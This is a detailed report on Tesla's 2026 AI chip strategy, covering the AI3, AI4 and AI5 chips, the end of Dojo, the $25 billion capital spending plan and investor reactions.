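# Tesla's 2026 AI chip strategy, its $25 billion spending plan and its purchase of an AI hardware startup

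## Tesla's chips and chip suppliers before 2026

Tesla, the American electric car maker run by Elon Musk, agreed in April 2026 to buy an artificial intelligence (AI) hardware company for up to $2 billion in Tesla shares and equity awards. Tesla (2026) disclosed the agreement in one sentence of its quarterly report, without naming the company, and in the same report forecast capital expenditure of more than $25 billion for the year, driven mainly by AI. Tesla had by then spent ten years designing its own chips and relying on other companies to make them.

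### From design to finished chip

Many chip companies are "fabless", meaning that they design chips but have no fabrication plant, or fab, to make them. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), the American trade body, defines a foundry as a firm that only manufactures other companies' designs. Tesla has been fabless for its own chips, using Samsung of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan as its foundries.

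Design begins with system architects, who decide which blocks the chip will have and may reuse some from earlier designs. Engineers then work out the logic and circuits and draw the layout for the masks, the stencils the foundry uses to print the circuit on silicon. Verification engineers simulate the design to catch errors before it goes to the foundry. The Semiconductor Industry Association lists this step separately from the later testing of physical chips.

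At tape-out, the finished design goes to the foundry for the first samples. TechNode (2025), citing a Reuters report on OpenAI's first chip, said that a company usually pays tens of millions of dollars for a tape-out and waits around six months for the finished chip. If the samples do not work, the engineers have to find the fault, correct the design and start the process again.

Volume production is slow too. According to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, manufacturing takes 12 weeks on average but can take more than six months for complex chips, and final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks. During assembly and testing, a contractor or the foundry cuts the silicon wafer into individual chips, tests them and mounts each in a package that connects it to other components. An AI processor also needs memory close by. In Musk's picture of the first sample of AI5,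 Tesla's next chip design, the chip sits on a module with twelve memory packages, according to Tom's Hardware.

Tesla's first car chip took three years and a month to go from the formation of its design team to customers' cars. According to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, Tesla formed the team in February 2016, sent the design for manufacture (tape-out) in August 2017 and received working samples that December. The engineers wanted changes, so they sent a revised version to the foundry in April 2018. Full production began shortly after that version passed its qualification tests in July, and customers' cars had the chip from March 2019. In their 2019 Hot Chips presentation, the chip's designers, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, listed the fast schedule of 14 months from architecture to tape-out among their development challenges.

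A company that designs chips but does not make them therefore depends on its suppliers, and spending more money cannot quickly change that. Engineers lay out a chip for one foundry's manufacturing process, and moving it to another foundry means redoing much of that work. There are also few alternatives, since TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to Taiwan News. The industry cannot add capacity quickly either, because a new fab takes 18 to 24 months to build on average, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022).

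Both kinds of dependence affected Tesla's plans in 2026. Musk announced an upgrade of the current car chip in April, but its timing depended on how quickly Samsung could make the necessary modifications, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* (2026). By November, Tesla had cut the upgrade's planned memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes (GB) because of high memory prices, according to 刘's *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily.

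### Training, inference and memory bandwidth

AI chips are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it, in Tesla's case mostly video from its cars, and adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs are good enough. Inference runs the finished model on new input, for example in a moving car. A training cluster fills a data center and can process examples in large batches, while a car's computer has to process each camera image as it arrives, use little power and be cheap enough for a mass-market car.

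In both jobs, the chip has to fetch data from memory before it can calculate with it. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. It depends on how many lines connect the chip to its memory and how fast each line is. Each chip in AI3, Tesla's first in-house car computer, has 128 lines to its memory, and each line carries about 4.27 billion bits a second, for a total of 68 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

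If a driving model has to run 30 times a second, the chip can fetch at most 2.3 GB from memory for each run at 68 GB/s, however fast its arithmetic is. If the model needs more data than that, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time. Designers can reduce this idle time by putting a small amount of very fast memory on the chip itself, but that memory takes up expensive silicon and is too small to hold a large model.

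### The car computers AI3 and AI4

Before 2019, Tesla's driving computers ran on Nvidia processors. Tesla started its own chip project in 2016 because, it said, no chip on the market suited autonomous driving. Jim Keller and Pete Bannon, both experienced chip architects, led the work. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI*, writes that the project was partly meant to cut Tesla's dependence on Nvidia.

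Tesla first called the resulting computer Hardware 3, or HW3, and later AI3. Samsung made its chip in Austin, Texas, on a 14-nanometer process. More advanced processes were available, but WikiChip attributes the choice to cost and the availability of ready-made circuit blocks. Tesla bought most of those blocks and itself designed the most important part for AI, an accelerator with a 96-by-96 grid of units that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. These operations made up 99.7% of the work in the image-recognition network that Bannon and colleagues used as an example.

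The various performance figures for this hardware are easy to confuse because each computer has two chips and each chip has two accelerators. One accelerator reaches about 36.9 trillion operations per second (TOPS), since its grid has 9,216 units that each perform two operations per clock cycle, at two billion cycles a second. The second chip provides redundancy. Both chips plan the car's actions independently, and the car acts only if the plans agree.

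At the launch in April 2019, Tesla compared the whole computer's 144 TOPS with 21 TOPS for Nvidia's Drive Xavier, VentureBeat (2019) reported. Nvidia called the comparison faulty, and MIT Technology Review pointed out that Tesla's board had less than half the processing power of Nvidia's equivalent computer. For Tesla, the improvement over the computer already in its cars mattered more. Tesla reported that AI3 handled 21 times as many frames per second on the same software, for about 25% more power.

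AI4, or Hardware 4, replaced its predecessor in new cars from early 2023. Its chip keeps the same basic design but has more of most components. Patel and Kostovic (2023), in *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, reported that it has three accelerators instead of two and a slightly faster clock. They also found that it uses GDDR6 memory, which is common on graphics cards, instead of LPDDR4, which is cheaper and uses less power. Yole Group, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, assumed that Samsung makes AI4 on its 7-nanometer process.

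| Per chip (two chips per computer) | AI3 | AI4 |
|---|---|---|
| In new cars | 2019 to early 2023 | from early 2023 |
| Manufacturing process | Samsung, 14 nm | Samsung, 7 nm (outside estimate) |
| General-purpose processor cores | 12 | 20 |
| AI accelerators | 2 | 3 |
| Peak AI performance | 73.7 TOPS | 121.7 TOPS |
| Memory | up to 8 GB, LPDDR4 | 16 GB, GDDR6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 68 GB/s | 224 GB/s (outside estimate) |

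Peak arithmetic speed rose by about two thirds from AI3 to AI4, while memory bandwidth more than tripled. Patel and Kostovic inferred that AI3's accelerators had been hard to use fully. This is plausible because Bannon and colleagues had designed AI3 to avoid accessing external memory wherever possible. They gave each accelerator 32 megabytes of fast memory, which works well as long as the networks stay small.

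Musk confirmed the weakness on Tesla's April 22, 2026 earnings call, saying that AI3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised Full Self-Driving (FSD), in which Tesla's software drives without a human watching the road. Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability* (2026) quoted him calling memory bandwidth "the choke point". He said AI3 has one eighth of AI4's bandwidth. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported that the admission applied to millions of cars, many of whose owners had paid thousands of dollars for autonomous driving.

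Musk's one-eighth figure does not match the published estimates. Eight times AI3's bandwidth would be about 546 GB/s. Patel and Kostovic's figure for AI4 is 3.3 times AI3's, and Electrek's *Tesla AI4 vs. NVIDIA Thor* gives a higher estimate of 384 GB/s, or 5.6 times. At Patel and Kostovic's figure, both AI4 chips together would have 6.6 times the bandwidth of a single AI3 chip. Musk may have rounded generously or counted something else. The gap between the two computers is large on any of these numbers, and he gave it as his reason for ruling out AI3.

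### Dojo, the training computer

Cars run AI models on inference chips, but those models are trained on computing clusters, for which Tesla still relied on Nvidia. In 2021 it was training on a supercomputer built from Nvidia's A100 processors, as Nvidia advertised on its blog. Tesla tried to replace such machines with Dojo, which Musk introduced in 2019 as a "super powerful training computer" for the video from Tesla's cars. According to SemiAnalysis' *Tesla Dojo*, the aim was to train larger and more complex networks with less money and electricity.

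TSMC made Tesla's D1 chip, which had an unusual design. Tesla packaged 25 of the chips together in a unit the size of a whole silicon wafer, so that data could pass quickly between them, and attached no external memory directly to them. The memory on the chips proved too small, and Tesla had to make a second chip, on a plug-in card, to connect more. Tesla had also economized on external memory in AI3. Patel and Kostovic judged the D1 architecture well suited to image networks but of no use for large language models, which need a great deal of memory bandwidth.

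Dojo was also late. Tesla missed several planned production starts in 2022 because of faults in the chip and the system around it, and volume production began only in mid-2023. At that time, by Patel and Kostovic's count, Tesla had about 16,000 A100s and 4,000 older Nvidia processors in-house, while Microsoft and Meta each had more than 100,000. Patel and Kostovic attributed part of the shortfall to the wait for D1.

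Ganesh Venkataramanan left in November 2023 after leading Dojo for five years (Ludlow and Gurman, 2023, *Tesla’s push into supercomputers, potentially worth $500 billion in added market value*). Bannon, the architect of AI3, took over the project. In January 2024, Tesla announced a $500 million Dojo supercomputer for Buffalo, New York. In the summer of 2025, Musk still expected a second Dojo cluster to operate "at scale" in 2026.

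On August 7, 2025, Bloomberg reported that Musk had ordered Dojo shut down and that Bannon was leaving. About 20 members of the team had recently joined DensityAI, a startup founded by Venkataramanan and other former Dojo leaders, and Tesla was moving the rest to other computing projects, according to the Bloomberg story published in The Star as *Tesla disbands dojo supercomputer team, unwinding key AI effort* (2025).

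Musk explained that Tesla should not split its resources between two very different chip designs. In a post quoted in Sri's *Elon Musk Reacts To Report Tesla Is Pulling Plug On Dojo Supercomputer*, he wrote that Tesla's coming inference chips, AI5 and AI6, would be "at least pretty good for training". A few days later he called the second-generation Dojo "an evolutionary dead end" and suggested that boards carrying many AI6 chips could replace the third-generation Dojo.

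Electrek (2025) was skeptical, with some reason, since only a month earlier Musk had said, "Dojo 2 is good, but Dojo 3 will be great." The engineering argument is still reasonable, because one line of chips costs less to develop than two. The departures may have made urgent a choice that Tesla would have faced anyway. Musk was still using the Dojo name in April 2026, when he said that work on a "Dojo3" was under way, according to TweakTown.

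For training, Tesla fell back on its existing suppliers. Nvidia had been its main source of training processors throughout, and the company now planned to rely more on Nvidia and AMD for computing and on Samsung for manufacturing, according to Reuters' *Tesla disbands Dojo supercomputer team, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). Musk had announced a $16.5 billion deal with Samsung in July 2025. Tesla (2025) said in its annual report that the collaboration covered US-made chips for both inference and training. It also reported that it had expanded Cortex, its training cluster at the Texas car factory, and was building a second cluster.

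### Capital spending from 2023 to 2025

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the cash a company spends on long-lived assets such as factories, machines and data centers. Tesla's capex includes processors for its own training clusters. It excludes chip designers' salaries and the chips installed in cars, which Tesla books as running costs. It also excludes purchases paid for in shares, such as that of the AI hardware company, because they use no cash.

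Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure. In 2025, Tesla's operations generated $14.7 billion and its capital expenditure was $8.5 billion, leaving free cash flow of $6.2 billion, according to the quarterly figures in its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026).

Tesla's capital expenditure was $8.9 billion in 2023 and $11.3 billion in 2024. The April 2026 plan to spend more than $25 billion was over twice the 2024 figure, the highest of the previous three years, and about $10 billion more than the cash Tesla's operations generated in 2025.

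## January to April 2026: the spending plan grows from $20 billion to $25 billion

### The January plan

On January 28, 2026, Tesla forecast capital expenditure of more than $20 billion for the year. That was more than it had spent in 2024 and 2025 combined, and almost twice what Wall Street expected, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Plots $20 Billion Splurge to Support Musk’s AI Future* (2026).

Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's chief financial officer, said the company would pay for six factories, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026): a lithium refinery, a plant for lithium iron phosphate (LFP) battery cells, a "Megafactory" for grid batteries, and factories for the Semi truck, the Cybercab and the humanoid robot Optimus. The Cybercab is a two-seat driverless taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla would also spend money on AI computing, more capacity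 at existing factories, and larger fleets of robotaxis and robots.

To make room for Optimus, Musk ended production of Tesla's two oldest cars, the Model S and Model X. Tesla planned to replace their production lines in Fremont, California, with one that could build a million robots a year. It gave up few sales, because all its models other than the Model 3 and Model Y made up less than 3% of deliveries in the last quarter of 2025.

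Tesla also revealed a $2 billion investment in xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI* (Mathews, 2026) reported that executives said Tesla would not have to spend as much on AI itself, and that xAI's software would help it manage huge fleets of driverless cars and robots. Taneja pointed out that Tesla's cars already used Grok. Musk, whose companies were on both sides of the deal, said that "a lot" of investors had asked for it. Any savings did not keep Tesla's own AI budget from rising again three months later.

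Investors took the news calmly. Tesla's shares rose about 1.8% in after-hours trading that evening.

### The April increase

On April 22, Tesla raised the forecast to more than $25 billion, roughly three times its 2025 spending (Bloomberg, *Tesla Boosts Spending Plan to $25 Billion for AI, Robot Push*, 2026). Musk brought up the spending at the start of the earnings call. He called it "well-justified for a substantially increased future revenue stream" and said that the other major technology companies were doing the same (Alvarez, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, 2026).

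Taneja reminded investors of the six factories and said that Tesla was investing more in AI, including the computing for its robotaxis and the launch of Optimus. Tesla had also begun to order equipment for making solar panels and for a research chip plant on its factory campus in Austin, Texas. He expected this phase of heavy investment to last "a couple of years".

Neither Musk nor Taneja said how Tesla would divide the additional $5 billion among these purposes. Musk said the research plant would cost about $3 billion. Tesla was only due to start building it in 2026, so it would probably spend some of that money in later years. Even if Tesla spent it all in 2026, $2 billion of the increase would remain for solar equipment, AI computing and everything else.

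### What the money was to buy

In its first-quarter documents and on the call, Tesla described its projects mostly by capacity and start date. It gave a price only for the research plant.

| Project | Plans and progress in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI training computers, Texas | Cortex 1 running, equal to more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors; Cortex 2 starting up, with an expected capacity of more than 130,000 |
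| Research chip plant, Austin | A few thousand silicon wafers a month; about $3 billion in total |
| Optimus | Fremont line for 1 million robots a year, to start in late July or August; Texas factory for an eventual 10 million, to start around summer 2027 |
| Robotaxis | First Cybercabs in production in Texas; a larger company-owned fleet |
| Batteries and their materials | LFP cells in Nevada, cathode material and lithium refining in Texas, all in early production |
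| Grid batteries and solar | Megapack 3 factory near Houston, to start later in 2026; first orders for solar manufacturing equipment |
| Semi truck | Pilot production in Nevada |
| Shops, service centers and chargers | More than 2,200 additional Supercharger stalls in the first quarter |

The Next Web's *Tesla raises 2026 capex to $25 billion* (2026) called the new production lines the largest spending category. That may well be true, but Musk and Taneja did not rank the categories on the call.

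Tesla also did not disclose how much of the $25 billion was for AI. In its 10-Q, the quarterly report that US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, Tesla attributed the spending to "our AI initiatives", in which it included computing and data centers, factories, research lines, the company's own fleet, shops, service centers and chargers. That definition covers nearly everything Tesla builds, so nobody can use it to calculate a meaningful AI share.

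Some of Tesla's AI spending was not capital expenditure. Musk named chip design among the investments, but Taneja counted AI5's development as an operating expense. In the first quarter, Tesla's research and development expenses rose 38% from a year earlier to $1.9 billion, and Tesla cited AI as one of the main reasons.

### What the $25 billion includes

Press accounts disagreed on whether the figure covered Tesla's chip factories, partly because there were two. One was the research plant in Austin, and the other was Terafab, a far larger factory that Tesla planned with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, to mass-produce chips.

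In January, Taneja said the $20 billion did not include Terafab or solar cell manufacturing. In April, he gave the new forecast, mentioned the orders for the research plant and the solar equipment right after it, and then said the spending would make free cash flow negative. He was evidently describing what the $25 billion would buy, so it almost certainly includes the research plant's 2026 costs. The 10-Q does not name the plant, but its reference to "R&D production lines and facilities" would fit.

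Terafab was mostly, and perhaps entirely, outside the figure. When an analyst asked who would pay for what, Musk said Tesla was building the research plant and SpaceX would take care of the first phase of the large factory. A second transcript, Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), has matching wording on this point. Musk said the companies had not worked out the rest and that both boards would have to approve any arrangement between them. Tesla therefore had no agreed share of the later phases to include in a forecast.

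Several outlets confused these details. The Next Web applied the name Terafab to the research plant and described it as a place for chip design. WardsAuto (2026) reported that Tesla had completed the AI5 design at the research plant, although the plant did not yet exist. Teslarati wrote that the January forecast left out AI chips and computing infrastructure, but Taneja had listed AI computing among the things the $20 billion would pay for.

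The xAI investment is not capital expenditure either, because the money bought shares in another company. Tesla's first-quarter accounts list the two separately. Of the $5.0 billion Tesla used for investing activities, $2.5 billion was capital expenditure, $0.5 billion went into short-term investments and $2.0 billion bought the stake. By then the stake consisted of SpaceX shares, because SpaceX had acquired xAI.

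Tesla agreed in April to buy an AI hardware company, paying in shares and equity awards rather than out of the $25 billion. Existing shareholders bear that cost, because each of their shares becomes a slightly smaller part of Tesla.

### How Tesla planned to pay

Tesla had $44.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March, along with $5.0 billion in unused credit and $9.0 billion of debt. Free cash flow for the first quarter was positive, at $1.4 billion, only because Tesla had spent just $2.5 billion on capital expenditure, a tenth of the full-year plan.

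Tully (2026) calculated in *Tesla stock dives on news that it earned next to nothing* that this left at least $22.5 billion for the remaining nine months, or $7.5 billion a quarter. Tesla's operations had generated about $4.1 billion a quarter over the previous year. At that rate, it would fall short by about $3.4 billion a quarter, or $10 billion by the end of December. On the call, Taneja had also forecast negative free cash flow for the rest of the year.

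Tesla could afford a $10 billion shortfall, which would still have left it with almost $35 billion. A second year of spending at the same rate would have used about $8.5 billion more, again assuming steady income from operations. These figures exclude any contribution to Terafab and any further investment like the one in xAI, which free cash flow does not include. The xAI investment had already used cash in the first quarter. Tesla's cash balance still grew by $0.7 billion, but only because financing, such as new debt, brought in $1.2 billion.

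In January, Tesla's executives said they planned to fund the spending mainly with cash Tesla already had, according to the Chinese summary in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. They said banks could finance the robotaxi fleet and Tesla might borrow for infrastructure. In the April 10-Q, Tesla wrote that periods of heavy spending "will necessitate additional funding beyond our operating cash flow", but also that its existing sources of funds were adequate for the next 12 months and the long term.

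Tesla also wrote that if its factories started up more slowly than expected, it could slow its capital spending to match.

### Musk's case and the investors' objections

Musk based his argument on products that Tesla was barely selling yet. He expected Optimus to become "probably the biggest product ever" from any company, and Cybercabs to make up most of Tesla's future cars. Both need AI chips in enormous numbers, and Musk did not believe the chip industry could supply them. IndustryWeek's *Tesla Capex Plans Balloon by Another $5 Billion* (2026) quoted him as saying, "We just anticipate hitting a wall if we don't make chips ourselves." He denied that the aim was to get better prices from suppliers. In January he had defended the company's taste for difficult projects more generally, saying he did not know how anyone creates value by solving easy problems.

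Musk's comparison with other technology companies is accurate but incomplete. The Next Web reported that Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 and Google $175 billion to $185 billion. It said Musk cited these figures, but they do not appear in the transcripts of the call. Tesla's plan was about an eighth of Amazon's. But Amazon and Google rent out much of their computing capacity to other businesses, so a new data center can bring in money soon after it opens. Tesla was building mostly for its own robots and robotaxis, and Musk said on the call that robotaxi revenue would probably not be significant until 2027.

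Tully doubted that Tesla could earn an adequate return on so much new capital when its existing business earned so little. He subtracted two items he considered unsustainable from the first-quarter profit of $491 million: $297 million from regulatory credits, which other carmakers buy from Tesla to meet emissions rules, and $173 million in gains on Bitcoin. That left $21 million in profit from Tesla's "core" business.

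The Bitcoin figure has the wrong sign. Tesla had a loss on its Bitcoin that quarter, as Taneja said on the call. The holding's value fell by $222 million, or about $173 million after tax. Tully's method requires adding the after-tax loss back, which gives a core profit of about $367 million. But Tully also left in about $480 million of one-time pre-tax benefits from warranty costs and tariffs, and Tesla had currency losses as well. Its underlying profit is therefore hard to estimate, but it was small compared with the planned spending of $7.5 billion a quarter.

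Tesla's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in a quarter with less than half a billion in profit. This is partly because profit is calculated after depreciation, which spreads the cost of factories Tesla has already paid for over many years, and after pay in shares, which takes no cash. Low profit therefore does not by itself mean that Tesla would run out of money. Tully's doubt about the return is harder to answer, because Tesla would have to earn enough from robots and robotaxis to justify the new factories, and in April it had no sales figures from which to estimate those earnings.

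Other analysts worried about the car business, which was supposed to support the company in the meantime. *Tesla postQ snapshot* (Mirajkar, 2026) found that first-quarter profit beat expectations but deliveries fell short. Tesla delivered 358,000 cars, 6% more than a year earlier, but analysts had expected 370,000. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush, who is usually enthusiastic about Tesla, called it an "underwhelming start" to the year, according to Axios' *Tesla's earnings rise, but AI expenses are adding up* (2026).

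Taneja answered that demand was recovering. He said Tesla had its largest first-quarter order backlog in more than two years and was limited mainly by its capacity to make battery packs. But Tesla also reported that it built 50,000 more cars than it delivered and that its stock of unsold vehicles grew from 15 to 27 days of sales. Some of those cars may have been on their way to customers, but a company that cannot make enough cars does not usually end the quarter with so many more of them unsold.

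Musk's record on timing was another reason for caution. As Mathews noted, he had been making promises about autonomous driving for over a decade, and he had fallen far behind his own schedules. In January he expected driverless Teslas in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of the year. By April he hoped for "a dozen or so" states, the low end of that range. He also said it was "literally impossible to predict" how many Optimus robots Tesla would build in 2026, because a new robot with 10,000 unique parts would go into production only as fast as the slowest part allowed.

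Tesla's shares rose around 4% in after-hours trading on April 22 because free cash flow was better than expected, then lost the entire gain as Musk and Taneja went through the spending plans. By midday on April 23, the shares were down 3.7%, at $373, according to Tully.

The fall was modest for a company that had just added $5 billion to its spending plan and announced negative cash flow. Tesla was worth about $1.4 trillion, and Tully estimated that its existing business justified only about $32 billion of that, even at a generous valuation. Correcting the Bitcoin figure raises his estimate by only a few billion dollars. Most of the share price already depended on robotaxis and robots, as RTÉ (2026) also pointed out, so shareholders who disliked the cost of building them had little other reason to hold the shares.

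## April 2026: the AI5 chip design is finished

On April 15, 2026, a week before Tesla raised its spending plan, Musk announced on X that his engineers had taped out AI5, the successor to the chip in Tesla's current cars. AI5 is an inference chip, and Tesla intends to use it first in Optimus robots and its own data centers. TSMC and Samsung will both manufacture it. Musk said it could become "one of the most produced AI chips ever" (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip*).

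### The chip and its two versions

Tesla left the graphics processor and image signal processor of its earlier chips out of AI5, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). This leaves more room for AI accelerators. An image signal processor turns raw camera data into a clean picture, so without one, Tesla's AI models presumably have to work from the raw data. Chips in a data center don't need an image signal processor because there are no cameras.

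凤凰网's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), a Chinese account of Tesla's chip roadmap, puts AI5's power draw at 250 to 800 watts, depending on the use. Even at 250 watts, a chip in a robot would use 2 kilowatt-hours of battery energy in an eight-hour shift.

TSMC will make AI5 on a 3-nanometer process in Arizona, and Samsung will make it on a 2-nanometer process in Taylor, Texas. Musk said the two versions would differ slightly because each foundry turns the design into physical circuits differently, according to 凤凰网's *称三星已完成特斯拉AI5芯片流片，将采用2nm工艺在得州工厂量产* (2026). With two foundries, Tesla can still get chips if one has problems, but it has to test its software on both versions.

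The press reported two tape-outs. EVwire explained that Tesla finished its own design in April and sent it to the foundries, and Samsung completed a separate tape-out for its process in July. News of Samsung's tape-out came from a LinkedIn post by James Kim, an engineer at Samsung's foundry business. He deleted the post after journalists noticed it, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) noted that TSMC's version had taped out several months earlier.

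Tesla originally planned to give AI5 144 GB of LPDDR5, a low-power memory common in phones. On October 1, 2026, Musk cut that to 72 GB to get enough memory for Optimus production and lower the cost. A day later he raised it to 96 GB because Tesla would otherwise have been the only customer for the lowest-density version, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026). Both reduced sizes are consistent with the twelve memory packages in Musk's April picture of the chip, at 6 GB or 8 GB each.

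*Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that Musk expected a "negligible effect on performance". According to *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* (박, 2026), he reasoned that bandwidth limits a robot more than memory size does, and Tesla had kept the planned bandwidth. That is plausible for any model that fits in the memory, since smaller packages can have the same number of connections. But the cut limits the model's size. At one byte per weight, 96 GB holds at most 96 billion weights, compared with 144 billion under the original plan.

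### Musk's performance claims

In October 2025, Musk said AI5 would be up to 40 times better than AI4 on some measures, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. 凤凰网 explained that this figure combines eight times the raw computing power with a fivefold gain from optimizing the silicon. On November 22, 2026, Musk put the raw gain at about ten times and the overall gain at up to 50 times, if Tesla engineers the chip and its software together. He added that the gains would vary by task, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw*.

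| Gain over AI4 | What it measures | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times, later 10 times | Raw arithmetic speed | Fits the expected specifications; no public test |
| 9 times, now 6 times | Memory size per chip | Follows from 144 GB and 96 GB, against 16 GB |
| 3.4 to 6.9 times | Memory bandwidth | Outside estimate that assumes a different type of memory |
| 40 times, later up to 50 times | Speed on some tasks, including gains from optimization | Musk's projection; no public test |

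Wccftech's *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out* put AI5's expected speed at close to 2,500 TOPS. This fits the tenfold figure when AI5 is compared with AI4's two-chip computer, and it is about 20 times the speed of a single AI4 chip. The memory figures, by contrast, compare single chips. AI5 has only three times as much memory as the whole AI4 computer, which has 32 GB.

Tesla could get the additional factor of five by building circuits for operations that AI4 performs in many small steps, but such circuits speed up only part of a program. If AI4 spends a fifth of its time on operations that AI5 performs 40 times as fast, and AI5 does everything else eight times as fast, the whole program runs about 9.5 times as fast. The speedup would get close to 40 only if AI4 spent nearly all its time on those operations.

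凤凰网 multiplied estimates of AI4's speed by the full factor of 40 and got 8,640 to 23,040 TOPS for AI5, which is 3.5 to 9 times Wccftech's figure. This calculation treats the optimization as if it were additional arithmetic.

AI5's memory bandwidth is less certain. 凤凰网 assumes GDDR6 or GDDR7 memory and gives a range of 768 to 1,536 GB/s, which corresponds to 384 memory lines at typical speeds for those types. But Musk says AI5 uses LPDDR5, which carries at most 6.4 billion bits a second per line. At that speed, 384 lines would deliver only about 307 GB/s, or 1.4 times AI4's estimated bandwidth. Tesla has probably used more lines or a faster variant, because otherwise AI5's accelerators would often have to wait for data.

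### From 2025 to 2027

Tesla first promised AI5 for cars in 2025. Electrek's *Tesla taped out AI5 chip, Musk says* (2026) lists most of the later dates, and a SemiWiki post gives the date from the July 2025 earnings call.

| Date of statement | What Musk or Tesla said |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | AI5 in cars in the second half of 2025 |
| July 2025 | Design "finished"; chip due at the end of 2026 |
| November 2025 | Volume production in mid-2027 |
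| January 2026 | Design "almost done" |
| April 2026 | Design taped out; robots and data centers to get the chip before cars |
| July 2026 | Volume production around mid-2027 |
| Late 2026 | Volume production in April 2027 |

The July 2026 date comes from that month's earnings call, as reported in *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감* (황, 2026), and the last date comes from EconoTimes. AI5 has slipped by about 16 to 24 months, depending on which dates you compare. The delay is longer for cars, because Tesla now plans to keep AI4 in them and has no firm date for switching to AI5.

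SamMobile (2026) nevertheless reported that Tesla had finished the tape-out 45 days ahead of "the original schedule", which can only mean a schedule Tesla set after the earlier delays. Musk said on the April call that the team had worked every weekend for six months, including holidays, and had found no major mistake that would have forced a delay.

Samsung's Taylor plant began production for Tesla in September, earlier than planned, according to Farooqui (2026) in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*. 凤凰网 reported in October that this was trial production and that mass production was still a goal for 2027.

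Volume production in April 2027 is possible but leaves little room for error. A car chip usually takes 12 to 18 months to go from tape-out to volume production, according to Electrek. TSMC's version taped out in April 2026, so it would reach volume production between April and October 2027. Samsung's version, which taped out in July, would follow between July 2027 and January 2028. Tesla took about a year with AI3, even though it had to send the foundry a revised design.

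### One chip for robots, cars and data centers

Musk had called solving AI5 an "existential" task for Tesla, according to Wccftech. The uses he described in April made the chip more urgent for robots than for cars. He now believed AI4 could drive far more safely than a human, so cars did not immediately need AI5. An investor pointed out in a question on the call that Musk had still said a month earlier that AI5 would go into the robotaxis.

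Optimus needs a powerful chip of its own because it cannot depend on a connection to a data center. Musk told analysts that a robot that loses its Wi-Fi or cellular signal "can't just get stuck", according to Equibles. He wanted Optimus to work for several hours without supervision. A larger model such as xAI's Grok would give it general instructions and handle complicated conversations, but the robot would need its own computer to see and move.

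Using the same chip in data centers means Tesla doesn't have to design a second one, and its engineers can reuse software. It also reduces the risk of ordering too many chips, which matters because Tesla cannot predict how many robots it will build. Musk said in October 2025 that he wanted a surplus of AI5 chips because Tesla could put the extra ones in data centers, according to VectorShift. Tesla also wants several hundred thousand finished boards ready before it switches car production to AI5, according to Electrek, and a shared chip makes it less risky to order that many.

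But a robot needs a cheap, low-power chip, while a data center can supply and cool chips that use much more power. Large models in data centers also need very high memory bandwidth and fast connections between chips. AI5's wide range of power draw lets Tesla run the same design at different speeds, but its LPDDR5 memory has less bandwidth than HBM, the stacked memory in Nvidia's data-center processors.

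Tesla's later plans suggest that this compromise has limits. Musk closed Dojo in 2025 to concentrate on one line of chips, but in November 2026 Tesla's roadmap again included a separate training chip, D3, made of several smaller chips with stacked HBM, as Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* reported. Tesla had also been training on AI4 chips alongside Nvidia's and planned to do the same with AI5. Musk said he was not trying to replace Nvidia, according to 42HOW's *Tesla's AI Advancements*.

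### AI6 and the Samsung contract

AI6 is meant for even more uses. On the July 2025 earnings call, Tesla said it could scale the design down for robots and cars or up for data centers, according to SemiWiki. Its planned memory is 144 GB of the newer LPDDR6, down from 216 GB before the October 2026 cuts. Under the November roadmap, AI6 would have 80 times AI4's computing performance, twice the gain Musk first claimed for AI5.

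Musk had suggested a nine-month design cycle for the chips after AI5, which Electrek called unheard of for a major redesign. By March 2026, AI6 had already slipped by about six months, to the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest, because too few of Samsung's 2-nanometer chips worked. In November, 凤凰网 wrote that AI6 was expected to launch in 2029 to 2030. If that is right, AI6 will come two to three years after AI5 instead of about half a year after it.

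Tesla's July 2025 contract with Samsung is worth $16.5 billion and runs until 2033, an average of about $2 billion a year. It first attracted attention mainly for AI6, which many in the industry expected to be the first Tesla design on Samsung's 2-nanometer process. The July 2026 tape-out showed that AI5 would come first. If AI6's later launch date holds, the Taylor plant will get work from Tesla years earlier than it would from AI6 alone. It is unclear whether AI5 orders count toward the $16.5 billion.

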